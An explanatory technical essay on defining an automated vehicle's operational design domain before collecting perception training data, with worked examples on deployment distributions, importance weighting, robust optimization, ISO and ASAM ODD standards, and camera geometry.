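# Defining where an automated vehicle will operate before collecting its training data

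## How perception systems learn from data, and what an operational design domain is

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. Its perception system provides that software with a description of the vehicle's surroundings. The system consists of sensors (cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) and programs that use the sensor signals to work out where the lanes run, which objects are pedestrians and which are parked vans, and how far away each one is. Other software uses this description to plan the braking and steering. If the perception system misses a stop sign, the vehicle may cross the junction without stopping.

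Nobody has a usable rule for what a pedestrian looks like in a raincoat, behind a pram, half hidden by a bus, so engineers do not write most perception software as rules. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automotive Perception Software Development* that developers instead train models on large annotated datasets, and that a bias in the data becomes a bias in the finished software. The choice of examples therefore determines much of what the software does, as a written specification would in ordinary programming. To choose the examples well, developers have to know where the vehicle will drive. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is built for.

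### Training, annotation and testing

The model in a modern perception system is usually a deep neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in pixels and outputs boxes around objects, with a class for each. Before training, the values are arbitrary and so is the output.

Annotation gives the training something to aim at. A person looks at a recorded image, draws a box around each pedestrian, cyclist or sign, and picks a class from a fixed list. (Software can do some of this, but Heyn and colleagues found in 2023 that it regularly failed to replace the human annotators.) A training program then runs the network on the image, compares the output with the annotation, and computes a number called the loss, which is large when the two disagree. It nudges the adjustable values in whatever direction makes the loss smaller, and repeats this over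 the whole dataset many times. For n images x₁ to xₙ with annotations y₁ to yₙ, training searches for the function f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The formula gives every image equal weight, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, so a situation influences the model in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Wheelchair users are rarer than people on foot, so a network trained on an ordinary sample of streets has few examples of them to learn from, although missing one is just as serious. Engineers can correct for this by giving some images extra weight or including more of them, but only for situations they have thought of. The formula also treats the annotations as correct. If annotators consistently assign the wrong class to a type of sign, the trained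 model will reproduce the mistake.

To find out whether the model works, engineers split the annotated recordings before training starts. They train on the largest part and use a smaller part, the validation set, to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They leave the test set unused until the end, because a network can fit its training images very closely and still do badly on new ones.

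The split between training and test data is easy to spoil. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set inflates the test score. Abrecht and colleagues, of the supplier Bosch, give the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes as an example of a more careful division, in which each city belongs to only one part. Even with a locked test set, a little information about it leaks into the model's development each time a team tests another version on it and keeps the better one.

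Cleanly separating the test recordings from the training recordings leaves a larger problem, because both normally come from the same collection, made with the same cars in the same towns. A good test score shows that the model copes with new images from those towns. If the vehicle will operate elsewhere, the test data no longer give an accurate estimate of performance in the field, as Abrecht and colleagues say. The annotations don't help either, because they cover the same streets. Checking the data requires a separate description of where the vehicle will operate.

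### The operational design domain

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, provides the standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD). An ODD is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, light, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent, and the definition leaves the list open. Several organizations have since published long lists of possible conditions.

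The ODD of a small electric shuttle in a town centre might be the mapped streets of two districts, by day, below 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain, with no snow on the road. At noon in a drizzle on a mapped street, the shuttle is inside its ODD. It is outside if there is snow on that street, or if it is one street beyond the edge of the map, even in sunshine. According to SAE International, a feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when all of them are within their limits at once.

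*Defining the operating environment*, guidance by Hawkins from the University of York, gives two reasons to limit an operational design domain. Sensors and algorithms fail in some conditions, such as when a low sun shines into a camera at an angle. The vehicle itself may also behave less predictably, such as when it needs much more road to stop on ice. SAE International adds that some limits may be unrelated to technology and reflect expected revenue or how much risk the company will accept.

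ODDs differ widely between products, and much of the difference depends on who is there to take over. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, which cover driver assistance, a human driver supervises throughout. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can have an ODD as narrow as freeways in fair weather, because the driver handles everything else. SAE International expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor their own ODD and refuse to operate outside it. It doesn't expect this of driver assistance, so a driver may well switch the feature on somewhere its engineers didn't intend.

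A Level 4 driverless service has no human driver to take over, so it must handle whatever it meets within its boundary and bring itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. The company chooses that boundary. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, listed a very broad ODD for California in August 2026, covering freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits and in all rain and fog. It excluded driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. The service is also limited to a geographic area, and Waymo needed approval from the state's motor vehicle department to expand that area in Northern California in November 2025.

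The level alone is a poor measure of how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep nearly everything unexpected out of their way. In a concept paper on ODDs, ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for vehicle development, contrasts a shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system meant only for a divided four-lane road in dry conditions. The shuttle's developers need recordings of thousands of cyclists at close range, which would be of little use to the motorway system's developers.

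A car meant to drive anywhere would be at Level 5, which has no ODD limits in the usual sense. It should manage any road and any weather that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE International still limits this requirement to roads "within its region of the world", so a car that can handle every road in the United States counts as Level 5 even if it may not cross into Canada or Mexico for legal or business reasons. A developer aiming for Level 5 would therefore still have to specify which region's roads to record.

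### What the designers planned for and what is out there

The ODD describes the conditions in which a vehicle is intended to operate. Engineers call the town's actual conditions the target operational domain, which BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines as the "real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment". *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) stresses that a vehicle's ODD changes whenever its sensors or design change. For example, a better camera may extend the shuttle's ODD into dusk, but it doesn't change the town's evening conditions.

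Suppose it snows in the town on ten days a year. Snow is then part of the target operational domain but outside the ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for writing ODDs, calls for risk mitigation in such cases, including manoeuvres that bring the vehicle to safety when it leaves its ODD. An ODD can also include conditions that the town lacks, as when a shuttle built to cope with trams goes to a town that has none. The standard is not entirely consistent about how well the ODD should match local conditions. It says that real conditions will often go beyond the ODD, but a few lines later it says that the ODD of any system operating in a place should include everything found there. These statements make most sense if the first describes what a buyer usually gets and the second what a buyer should demand.

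Both descriptions list what can occur, but neither has to include how often. Those frequencies matter a great deal for a model trained to minimize average error. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of situation occurs where the system is used, and the collection distribution is how often it occurs in the recordings. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a dataset for an aviation system that finds the runway in camera images. In its example, Toulouse and Montreal may both have weather within the permitted limits, but the weather is distributed differently at the two airports, so the data requirements may have to differ by airport.

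Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 6% in rain. The team recorded its data in a dry region, so only 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in rain, and the measured miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%. If the shuttle then goes into service in a wet town where 30% of pedestrians appear in rain, the miss rate becomes 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%. The rate doubles even though the software is the same, the ODD included rain, and the dataset contained some rain.

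A check for missing conditions would not catch this. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which sets out a way of designing urban driving datasets, calls everything the sensors captured the "recorded ODD" and compares it with the defined ODD to decide what to record next. This comparison finds the absent tram, but it finds the shortage of rain only if it also covers how much of each condition was recorded.

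The recordings need not copy the town exactly. Rare and dangerous situations should appear more often in the recordings than they do in the town, for the reason given in the wheelchair example. But a team that deliberately departs from the deployment distribution needs at least a rough idea of it. The team can only estimate that distribution because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, developers only ever see samples of the world.

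### Who does the work

In much of the car industry, the people who could supply that rough idea work for different companies from the people who make the recordings.

The vehicle manufacturer, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), decides which features a car will have and where to sell it, and is accountable to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires most manufacturers that want to deploy driverless cars to certify at least 50,000 miles of automated test driving on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". A customer may know the area even better than the manufacturer does. ISO gives the example of a city council that specifies an ODD in its tender for an automated transport service.

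The perception system often comes from a supplier. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, report that suppliers do much of the industry's product development, either alone or with the manufacturer. Another firm may record the data, using cars fitted with sensors. An annotation firm then receives the images with labelling instructions. Some companies do several of these jobs themselves.

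Instructions pass down the chain, and the collected data pass back up. An engineer interviewed by Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues described the instructions as Word documents that set out the distribution and quantity of data to collect. Such a document can specify "20% rain" without naming the country that figure applies to.

This suggests that the collecting firm often does not know where the vehicle will be sold. The interviews do not establish this directly, but there are good reasons to expect it. The manufacturer decides where to sell the vehicle, and it may not have decided when recording starts or may change its mind afterwards. The collecting firm's contract may be with the supplier, who has no need to pass on a customer's sales plans. Recordings are also expensive, so their owners want to reuse them, perhaps for a car that nobody had planned when the recordings were made. A driver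 who is given only a quota of kilometres will sensibly fill it on nearby roads.

The annotators are even further removed from the vehicle's deployment. They may be labelling signs from a country they have never visited, without having been told where the vehicle will operate.

Someone in this chain has to gather information about the streets where the vehicle will drive, write it down, and pass it to the people who send out the recording cars. What do those people need to know about the area before recording begins, and in how much detail?

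## Why data selection and data correctness depend on the place of use

From interviews in the Swedish car industry, Heyn and colleagues concluded that data variation (the range of situations and objects in a dataset) and data correctness both depend on understanding the deployment environment before collection starts. One engineer told them that deciding where to collect "requires an understanding of where the function in the end will be used".

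Interviews can show that experienced engineers believe data selection and data correctness depend on the place of use, but not that they are right. A team might hope to collect data first and correct the mixture later, or to train a model that works in any town. The claim about data selection can be written as a short formula, which makes it possible to test both hopes. The claim about data correctness is harder to state precisely, because Heyn and colleagues had practitioners vote on the importance of data correctness without defining it.

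### One dataset, two towns

Sort everything the vehicle will meet into conditions that don't overlap, such as clear days, clear nights and snow. For each condition c, let p(c) be its share of the images the vehicle will take in service, and e(c) the share of those images on which the model makes a mistake. Then:

deployment error = sum over all c of p(c) × e(c)

The values p(c) make up the deployment distribution. The shuttle's overall miss rate in the rain example was a sum of this kind. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the same formula to a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai divides the conditions as finely as possible, treating each input as its own condition, which the model gets either right or wrong. Pai considers a careful description of how often the inputs occur a key requirement in defining an ODD.

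Suppose a pedestrian detector makes mistakes on 2% of daytime images, 6% of night images and 30% of images taken in snow. Two towns want to buy a shuttle that uses it.

| Condition | Error rate | Share in southern town | Contribution to error | Share in northern town | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2% | 80% | 1.6 points | 40% | 0.8 points |
| Clear night | 6% | 20% | 1.2 points | 30% | 1.8 points |
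| Snow | 30% | 0% | 0 points | 30% | 9.0 points |
| All conditions | | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 11.6% |

If the manufacturer tolerates an error of 5%, the dataset used to train this detector is good enough for the southern town but falls far short for the northern one. The images, labels and trained model are the same in both cases, so examining them alone could not have shown whether the dataset was good enough for either town.

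The towns also differ in what the team should record next. If more snow recordings halved the error in snow, the northern error would fall from 11.6% to 7.1%, while the southern error would stay at 2.8%. Spending a week waiting for snow is therefore the team's best investment for the northern customer, but it would not help the southern one.

The deployment distribution also helps a team decide how far its recordings should depart from it. Suppose that the error in each condition is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images from it, that two conditions are equally hard, and that images of one teach the model nothing about the other. To minimize the average error in deployment, the team should record each condition in proportion to p(c) raised to the power 2/3. A condition that makes up 10% of the driving should therefore supply about 19% of the images. Real learning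 curves are less regular, but any calculation of this kind requires p(c).

This argument holds only if the error rate differs between conditions. A model that makes mistakes on 3% of images in every condition has a 3% error in every town, regardless of p(c). Advocates of very large datasets hope to come close to this. To find out whether they have, they must measure e(c) for each condition, which requires a list of conditions and test images of each. Without p(c), we can only say that the error of the detector in the table is between 2% and 30%.

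More test images don't help if they come from the wrong place. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to measure the sign detector's error to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being further out. This holds only if the images come from a distribution that represents the place of use, so even a million images from the southern town would leave the error in snow as uncertain as before.

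Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so the sum should also include a factor, s(c), for the harm a mistake does in each condition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, similarly want a dataset to represent higher-risk inputs better. Accounting for severity can drastically change a team's priorities. The sum still includes p(c), though, and s(c) also depends on the place, because missing a pedestrian at 15 km/h in a shopping street is less dangerous than at 80 km/h on a country road.

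Even e(c) can vary from place to place. "Clear night" includes both lit boulevards and unlit lanes, so an error rate measured on clear nights in one town may not hold in another.

### Correcting the mixture afterwards

Perhaps the team can record wherever is convenient and adjust the proportions once the manufacturer has decided where to sell. Statisticians have a standard method for this, called importance weighting, and Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, review its many uses. If q(c) is the collection distribution, each image from condition c gets the weight:

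w(c) = p(c) / q(c)

An image counts three times if its condition is three times as common in the town as in the recordings. On average the correction is exact, because q(c) cancels, so the sum of q(c) × [p(c) / q(c)] × e(c) equals the sum of p(c) × e(c). Engineers can multiply each image's loss by its weight in training, and each mistake by its weight in testing.

Suppose snow makes up only 1% of the northern town's recordings, and the other 99% contain day and night in the town's own ratio of four to three. The unweighted test score is 4.0%, because snow barely affects it. With weighting, each snow image counts 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 times and every other image 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.71 times. The score becomes the correct 11.6%.

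Weighting works, but the team still has to know the town, because p(c) is the numerator of every weight. Engineers often estimate the weights by comparing the labelled recordings with unlabelled images from the target. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume that such images are available. For a shuttle, someone must already have driven a camera through the streets where it will operate. Kimura and Hino warn that the estimates become much less accurate when the two sets of images differ substantially, which is when the team most needs them.

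If the recordings contain no snow, the weight for snow is 0.30 / 0, which is undefined. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, state the general condition that whatever can occur in the target must also be able to occur in the data. A team that breaks this condition may get no warning, because the program can attach weights only to images that exist. If the program then scales those weights to add up to 100%, as programs commonly do, it calculates an error of 3.7% for a town where the true figure is 11.6%.

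A few snow images are better than none, but not by as much as one might hope. In a dataset of 100,000 images, the 1% with snow comes to 1,000 images, and these have to stand for 30% of the town's driving. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. There are n × q(c) images with the weight p(c) / q(c), so the weights add up to n and their squares to n times the sum of p(c)² / q(c). Dividing gives:

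effective sample size = n / [sum over all c of p(c)² / q(c)]

For the northern town, the sum is 0.70² / 0.99 + 0.30² / 0.01 = 0.495 + 9 = 9.495, so the 100,000 images are worth about 10,500 images recorded in the town's own proportions. According to Maia Polo and Vicente, this equivalent number of images also matters for training, because the smaller it is, the weaker the mathematical guarantee that a model that does well on the weighted data will do well in the target.

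The figure of 10,500 is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticize the formula because its result does not depend on what the user wants to estimate. For estimating only the error in snow, the dataset is worth about 3,300 images from the northern town, since that many would include the same number of snow images, 1,000. For the error by day it is worth about 141,000, although the formula can never give more than the dataset's actual size of 100,000. Elvira and colleagues add that the formula uses only the weights, not how varied the images are. A thousand nearly identical frames from one snowy afternoon count as much as a thousand from different streets and winters, so a dataset taken from video may be worth far less than 10,500 images.

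Weighting can also correct for too much. Suppose half the buses in the recordings are red and half blue, while nine in ten of the town's buses are blue. Weighting for bus colour adds a second sum, 0.9² / 0.5 + 0.1² / 0.5 = 1.64. If colour is independent of the weather, the two sums multiply, and the effective sample size falls from 10,500 to about 6,400. The detector does not improve, because pedestrians look the same beside either bus. Jiao and colleagues analyse this unnecessary loss and try to avoid it by first learning which input features matter for the label. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that accounting for more attributes can never raise the effective sample size in the long run. A useful description of a town therefore concentrates on the differences that affect the vehicle's task.

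Large weights also make training less stable. A snow image with a weight of 30 influences the model as much as 42 of the other images, so a few unusual ones can change the result considerably. Kimura and Hino describe ways to reduce large weights, such as raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root, for example, reduces a weight of 30 to about 5.5. This makes training steadier, but the weighted mixture no longer matches the town.

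Weighting training examples may have little effect on deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data and a standard collection of small photographs. The results broadly agreed with earlier work in which weighting had its main effect early in training, and they cast doubt on the method's use for deep networks. The experiments were small and far removed from a commercial perception system, but a team that relies on weighting to correct a badly chosen dataset still takes a risk it could have avoided by recording more of the missing conditions, such as snow.

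### What makes a label correct

Importance weighting also assumes that the right label for a given image is the same everywhere. Jiao and colleagues define covariate shift this way, as a change in the mixture of inputs but not in the relation between an input and its label. The assumption is fairly safe for pedestrians but often fails for road markings. In the United States a yellow line separates traffic moving in opposite directions, whereas in Germany yellow lines mark a temporary layout at roadworks and override the white ones. The two can look alike in a photograph. If an annotator gives the German line its American meaning, weighting cannot correct the label, because it changes only how much the image counts.

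The place of use matters more to some meanings of "correct" data than to others. A dataset may be called correct because each label names its object correctly; for example, a box marked "cyclist" surrounds a cyclist. A careful annotator can check this anywhere, except for things like yellow lines, whose meaning depends on local convention. If Heyn and colleagues meant only this kind of correctness, their claim is too strong.

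Correctness may also mean that the list of classes makes the distinctions the vehicle will need. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. An annotator who can choose only "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "car" can follow the instructions and still label a scooter rider travelling at 20 km/h as a pedestrian. Planning software designed for pedestrians moving at walking pace may then brake too late. The same list does no harm in a town without scooters. Another town may need separate classes for trams, three-wheeled taxis, bus-lane markings or signs that exist only in that country.

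Merging two classes later takes a line of code, but splitting one means people have to look at the images again. A team that doesn't know its market should therefore lean towards finer classes. But it can't make every distinction, and one engineer told Heyn and colleagues it was "hard to know what the future expects and what type of classes we want". Kimura and Hino survey methods for cases where the target contains classes that the training data lack. Such methods can help a model label unfamiliar objects "unknown", which is safer than a confident mistake but doesn't establish what the vehicle must do at an unfamiliar sign.

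Finally, "correct" may mean that the sample as a whole is true to the place. A dataset with faultless labels and an ideal class list still misrepresents the northern town if only 1% of it shows snow. Correctness in this sense depends on the place of use, but this repeats the argument about selection. Correctness adds a new argument only through the class list, and Heyn and colleagues are right about that, because nobody can say which distinctions a vehicle needs without knowing what is on its streets.

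Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace a specification, because a training set is a finite list that may not represent the potentially infinite number of cases a specification covers. They reviewed the verification and testing methods recommended in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and found that about half are unusable without a specification of what the software should do, even if engineers can understand the software itself. Because perception can't be fully specified, they propose partial specifications, along with dataset requirements that a team can check the data it collects against.

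### Training for the worst case

A team could decline to bet on any particular town. It could consider all plausible deployments and train the model that does best in the worst of them. This method, distributionally robust optimization, replaces the single deployment distribution with a set U of distributions:

choose the model with the smallest value of [the largest sum of p(c) × e(c), over all p in U]

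Kimura and Hino note that one can read it as importance weighting without a specified target domain, which seems to be what a supplier with no customer yet would want.

Suppose U contains every possible mixture of day, night and snow. The worst mixture for the detector in the table is snow all year round, with an error of 30%, so training concentrates on snow. Suppose the resulting model makes mistakes on 8% of images by day, 10% at night and 12% in snow. Its worst-case error has fallen from 30% to 12%, and its error in the northern town has fallen from 11.6% to 9.8%. In the southern town, where it never snows, the error has tripled from 2.8% to 8.4%. A company that sells only to southern towns would get this higher error and no benefit, because its vehicles will never drive in snow.

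Leaving snow out of U would fix this for that company, but someone has to know that the company sells only to southern towns. The choice of U can't be avoided, and it matters a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation* (2022) explains that the method guarantees a limit on the real error only when U contains the real distribution, and that constructing such a set is a key challenge. Making U enormous doesn't solve the problem, because U may then include distributions inconsistent with the original one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) warns that such distributions can lead to an overly conservative model that performs poorly on average.

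Researchers commonly define U in two ways, and both implicitly describe the domain. The first includes all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded data, so whoever sets the distance decides how different from the recordings a future town may be. The second divides the data into groups, such as day, night and snow, and protects the model against every mixture of them. Someone must choose the groups, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the standard method needs a group label on every image, though the paper offers a method that needs fewer. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), the standard set consists of mixtures of the groups' own distributions. If nobody recorded snow, no mixture contains it, so the worst case cannot include snow.

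A team that trains for the worst case still has to describe the domain before it can train, but the description can be looser. Instead of exact frequencies for one town, the team can use a statement such as "towns in northern Europe, with snow on up to a third of days", which includes a place, a condition and a limit.

### How much of the description has to come first

The description can't be complete, and nothing above shows that it must be final before the first recording. Abrecht and colleagues point out that once a specification goes down to the colour and texture of objects, and eventually to pixels, the possible combinations become practically infinite. They want the ODD to determine the data collection strategy. Recording in many different real situations should then capture details that nobody thought to specify.

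The first description of the ODD is also unlikely to be final. Heyn and colleagues ask for an understanding of the environment in advance, but they also report that companies don't entirely know the ODD at the start and "discover" it together during development. They advise practitioners to accept that they can only arrive at a data specification iteratively. This advice is compatible with understanding the environment first if the team treats that understanding as a working description and expects to revise it.

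Even a rough description of the place of use helps. Suppose the team knows only that the shuttle may have to run in snow, and includes snow in 10% of its 100,000 images instead of 1%. If the northern town buys the shuttle, the effective sample size is about 69,000 instead of 10,500, even though snow is three times as common there as in the dataset. If a town without snow buys it, the effective sample size is still 90,000.

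Teams can therefore refine the frequencies as the manufacturer's plans become clearer. They have much less room for error about which conditions occur at all and which objects the vehicle must tell apart, because later calculations cannot add conditions that nobody recorded or distinctions that annotators did not make.

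## Writing a domain description that can guide data collection

Engineers who list a town's conditions and objects from memory will leave things out. In July, for example, they are likely to forget the snowbanks that hide the edge of a road in February. Several organizations have published lists that a team can work through instead.

A completed checklist is of little use to a recording crew. "Rain: yes" could mean drizzle or a cloudburst, and it doesn't specify which camera to use or how high to mount it. The team has to add measurements, permitted combinations of conditions and sensor details, and mark which entries are guesses.

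### Starting from a published list

ISO 34503, a standard for writing ODDs, divides operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and signs. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they stay in the same place even when their state changes. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

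The groups branch into finer attributes. A category such as "distributor road" helps the crew decide where to drive, but the finer attributes are more useful for perception because they describe what the camera records. Lane markings, for example, can be clear, blurred, missing or temporary. The edge of a road can be a painted line, a gravel shoulder, grass or a snowbank. Signs can be in different languages.

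*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) had already set out the same three groups for the British specification PAS 1883. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025. Its replacement, *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. It includes examples of how to describe rain and wind that vary in space and time, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

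AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, has developers start from the route. They identify the road network, describe its infrastructure, note the constraints on operating there, and then write a narrative that outsiders can follow. The consortium considers it harder to start from general road classes, which are subjective and inconsistent. Its method suits the shuttle because someone can walk through both districts using ISO's list. Nobody can do that for a car sold across a continent, so the car's developers have to rely on road classes and check a sample of real roads against them.

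The six-layer model, which came out of German research on testing automated vehicles, divides the driving environment into the road network and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Giving temporary changes their own layer helps with data collection because a street map shows the permanent road, but the crew has to go looking for roadworks.

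These schemes cover many kinds of object but may not describe each in much detail. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) adds seven levels of detail, from broad groups such as vegetation, through single objects, to parts such as a pedestrian's hand. A detector that has to recognize a police officer's signals needs training data in which hands are clearly visible, and an entry for "pedestrians" doesn't guarantee that.

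A domain description can quickly become detailed. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extended part of ISO's list to 232 concepts to test image-recognition models. These included 55 kinds of road marking and 12 weather conditions, but no moving objects.

ISO treats all attributes as equally important, which is reasonable for a shared vocabulary but doesn't help a team set a recording budget. The team may leave out attributes that are irrelevant to its system, and a sensible rule is to keep an attribute if it changes what the sensors record or what the vehicle must do. In most towns, bus colour would change neither, so the team could leave it out.

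### Turning "good weather" into numbers

If the shuttle's manufacturer promises service in "good weather", the drivers collecting data may disagree about whether drizzle counts. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, so the team has to work out which weather conditions interfere with the shuttle's operation. For a camera, these are likely to include rain, fog and glare.

ISO gives light rain, below 2.5 millimetres per hour (mm/h), as an example of a rainfall limit. The limit also needs an averaging time. A ten-minute shower at 12 mm/h delivers 2 mm, so an hourly gauge reading will indicate light rain, even though every image from the shower shows much heavier rain. Averaging over five minutes would avoid most of this error. ISO also allows limits on duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rainfall.

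The words "light" and "heavy" can't replace the numbers. An example in ASAM's concept paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with droplets over 1 mm across. Rain at 3 mm/h is then neither light by ISO's example nor heavy by ASAM's. Surface water also needs its own entry, because a street may still be wet enough to reflect headlights an hour after the rain stops.

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km. That would be a very cautious limit for a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. If the shuttle takes one second to react and then brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs about 13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 3) = 46 metres to stop. The team might set the minimum visibility at 200 metres to leave a margin for late detection and for the difference between what a visibility sensor measures and what a camera can detect.

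Glare depends on where the sun is relative to the camera. For a level camera pointing along the street, the angle θ between the sun and the centre of the image follows from the sun's height above the horizon, h, and the difference between its compass direction and the street's, Δ:

cos θ = cos h × cos Δ

With the sun 8° above the horizon and 10° to one side of the street's direction, θ is about 13°, so the sun is in the picture if the camera's field of view is 60° wide. If the shuttle drives the same street in the opposite direction a minute later, θ is about 167° and the sun is behind it. Both trips would be recorded as "daylight". A team can calculate θ from the time, location and heading stored with each image, without an extra instrument. Cloud matters too, and Khastgir lists units for cloud cover (oktas, or eighths of the sky) and illumination (lux).

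The calculation also shows that the team can't realistically exclude glare, because a shuttle can't suspend service each time it turns west on an October afternoon. Glare has to be inside the ODD, and the crew can use the formula to work out when and in which direction to drive each street to record it.

Each entry should be a label that a person or a program can assign to a recording. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described sorting camera data by the descriptions in the ODD to find what was missing. "Good weather" would be too vague for this. Some attributes, such as blurred lane markings, are hard to measure with an instrument, but a few reference photographs can help annotators judge them more consistently.

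### Permitted, excluded and conditional attributes

The team also has to decide how to treat conditions that the description doesn't mention. A permissive description includes them in the ODD, while a restrictive one excludes them. ASAM generally recommends the restrictive approach but considers the permissive one useful for very broad ODDs. If the shuttle's description were permissive and left blank, the crew would have to record everything in the underlying list, including motorways.

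Broad entries have a similar effect. Under ISO's rules, a team that permits "rainfall" permits rain of every intensity, and a team that permits a zone permits everything inside it apart from stated exceptions. An engineer who writes "rainfall" but means drizzle has therefore committed the company to operating in cloudbursts and collecting the recordings needed for them.

Other conditions are acceptable only in certain combinations. ISO's example is a vehicle that may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. (Khastgir used the same two numbers in miles per hour, equal to 113 and 64 km/h, so the unit should always be written.) Listing the ranges separately, with speeds from 0 to 70 km/h and rain from 0 to 2.5 mm/h, would permit 70 km/h in the rain.

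*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) therefore distinguishes an ODD's taxonomy, which lists the parameters, from its ontology, which describes how they influence one another. Researchers often picture an ODD as a region in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Some use a convex region with flat sides, in which every point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Such a region can't represent ISO's rule, under which the vehicle may drive at 70 km/h with no rain and at 40 km/h in 2 mm/h of rain, but not at the midpoint, 55 km/h in 1 mm/h.

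Under this rule, the crew needs few images taken at 60 km/h in rain. It still needs some because ISO calls for testing inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it. Engineers have to check that the vehicle detects when it is going too fast for the rain.

A vehicle's own limits also differ from the limits on what happens around it. ASAM's concept paper compares an imaginary vehicle and city. The vehicle can't handle dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow, all of which the city may have, so it isn't fit to drive itself there. The vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h and the city's traffic moves at up to 60 km/h, but this is acceptable if the vehicle can cope with faster traffic. The recordings must then include cars travelling at 60 km/h, even if the recording vehicle never exceeds 50 km/h.

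Comparing hundreds of such entries by hand is tedious, but a program can do it if they are in a machine-readable format. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its format, OpenODD, in April 2025. A team can write an OpenODD description in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), as a table, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate it between these forms. So the recording crew can read a spreadsheet while a program uses the same rules to check whether each recording lies inside the ODD.

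A formal language doesn't prevent errors of meaning. One example in ASAM's earlier concept paper is meant to allow driving at up to 40 km/h in heavy fog, but a line in one of the two draft notations appears to exclude those low speeds as well. The paper recommends automatic checks for contradictions, but these can miss a rule that is consistent yet different from what its writer intended. Someone should therefore test the description on a few real recordings that everyone agrees are inside or outside the domain.

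OpenODD also doesn't address dataset management or dataset coverage, as Rabe points out in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, so much of the work on data falls to its users. ASAM's concept paper treated probabilities as optional, but a team that wants the description to guide its recordings should attach an estimated frequency to each important condition.

### Describing the camera as well as the town

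Everything so far describes the world outside the vehicle, but the network receives an array of pixels, which also depends on the lens, image size and camera position. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) calls the operating environment the semantic input space, and the format and characteristics of the sensor data the syntactic input space. An ODD written to ISO's structure covers the semantic input space, while the vehicle's design determines the syntactic input space.

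A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° horizontal field of view has a focal length, f, of 960 / tan 30° = 1,663 pixels. A pedestrian of height H at distance d appears f × H / d pixels tall, so someone 1.7 metres tall at 80 metres appears about 35 pixels tall. With a 120° lens, the focal length is 554 pixels and the same person appears only 12 pixels tall. Both images meet the description "pedestrian at 80 metres on a clear day", but the second contains much less information about the pedestrian.

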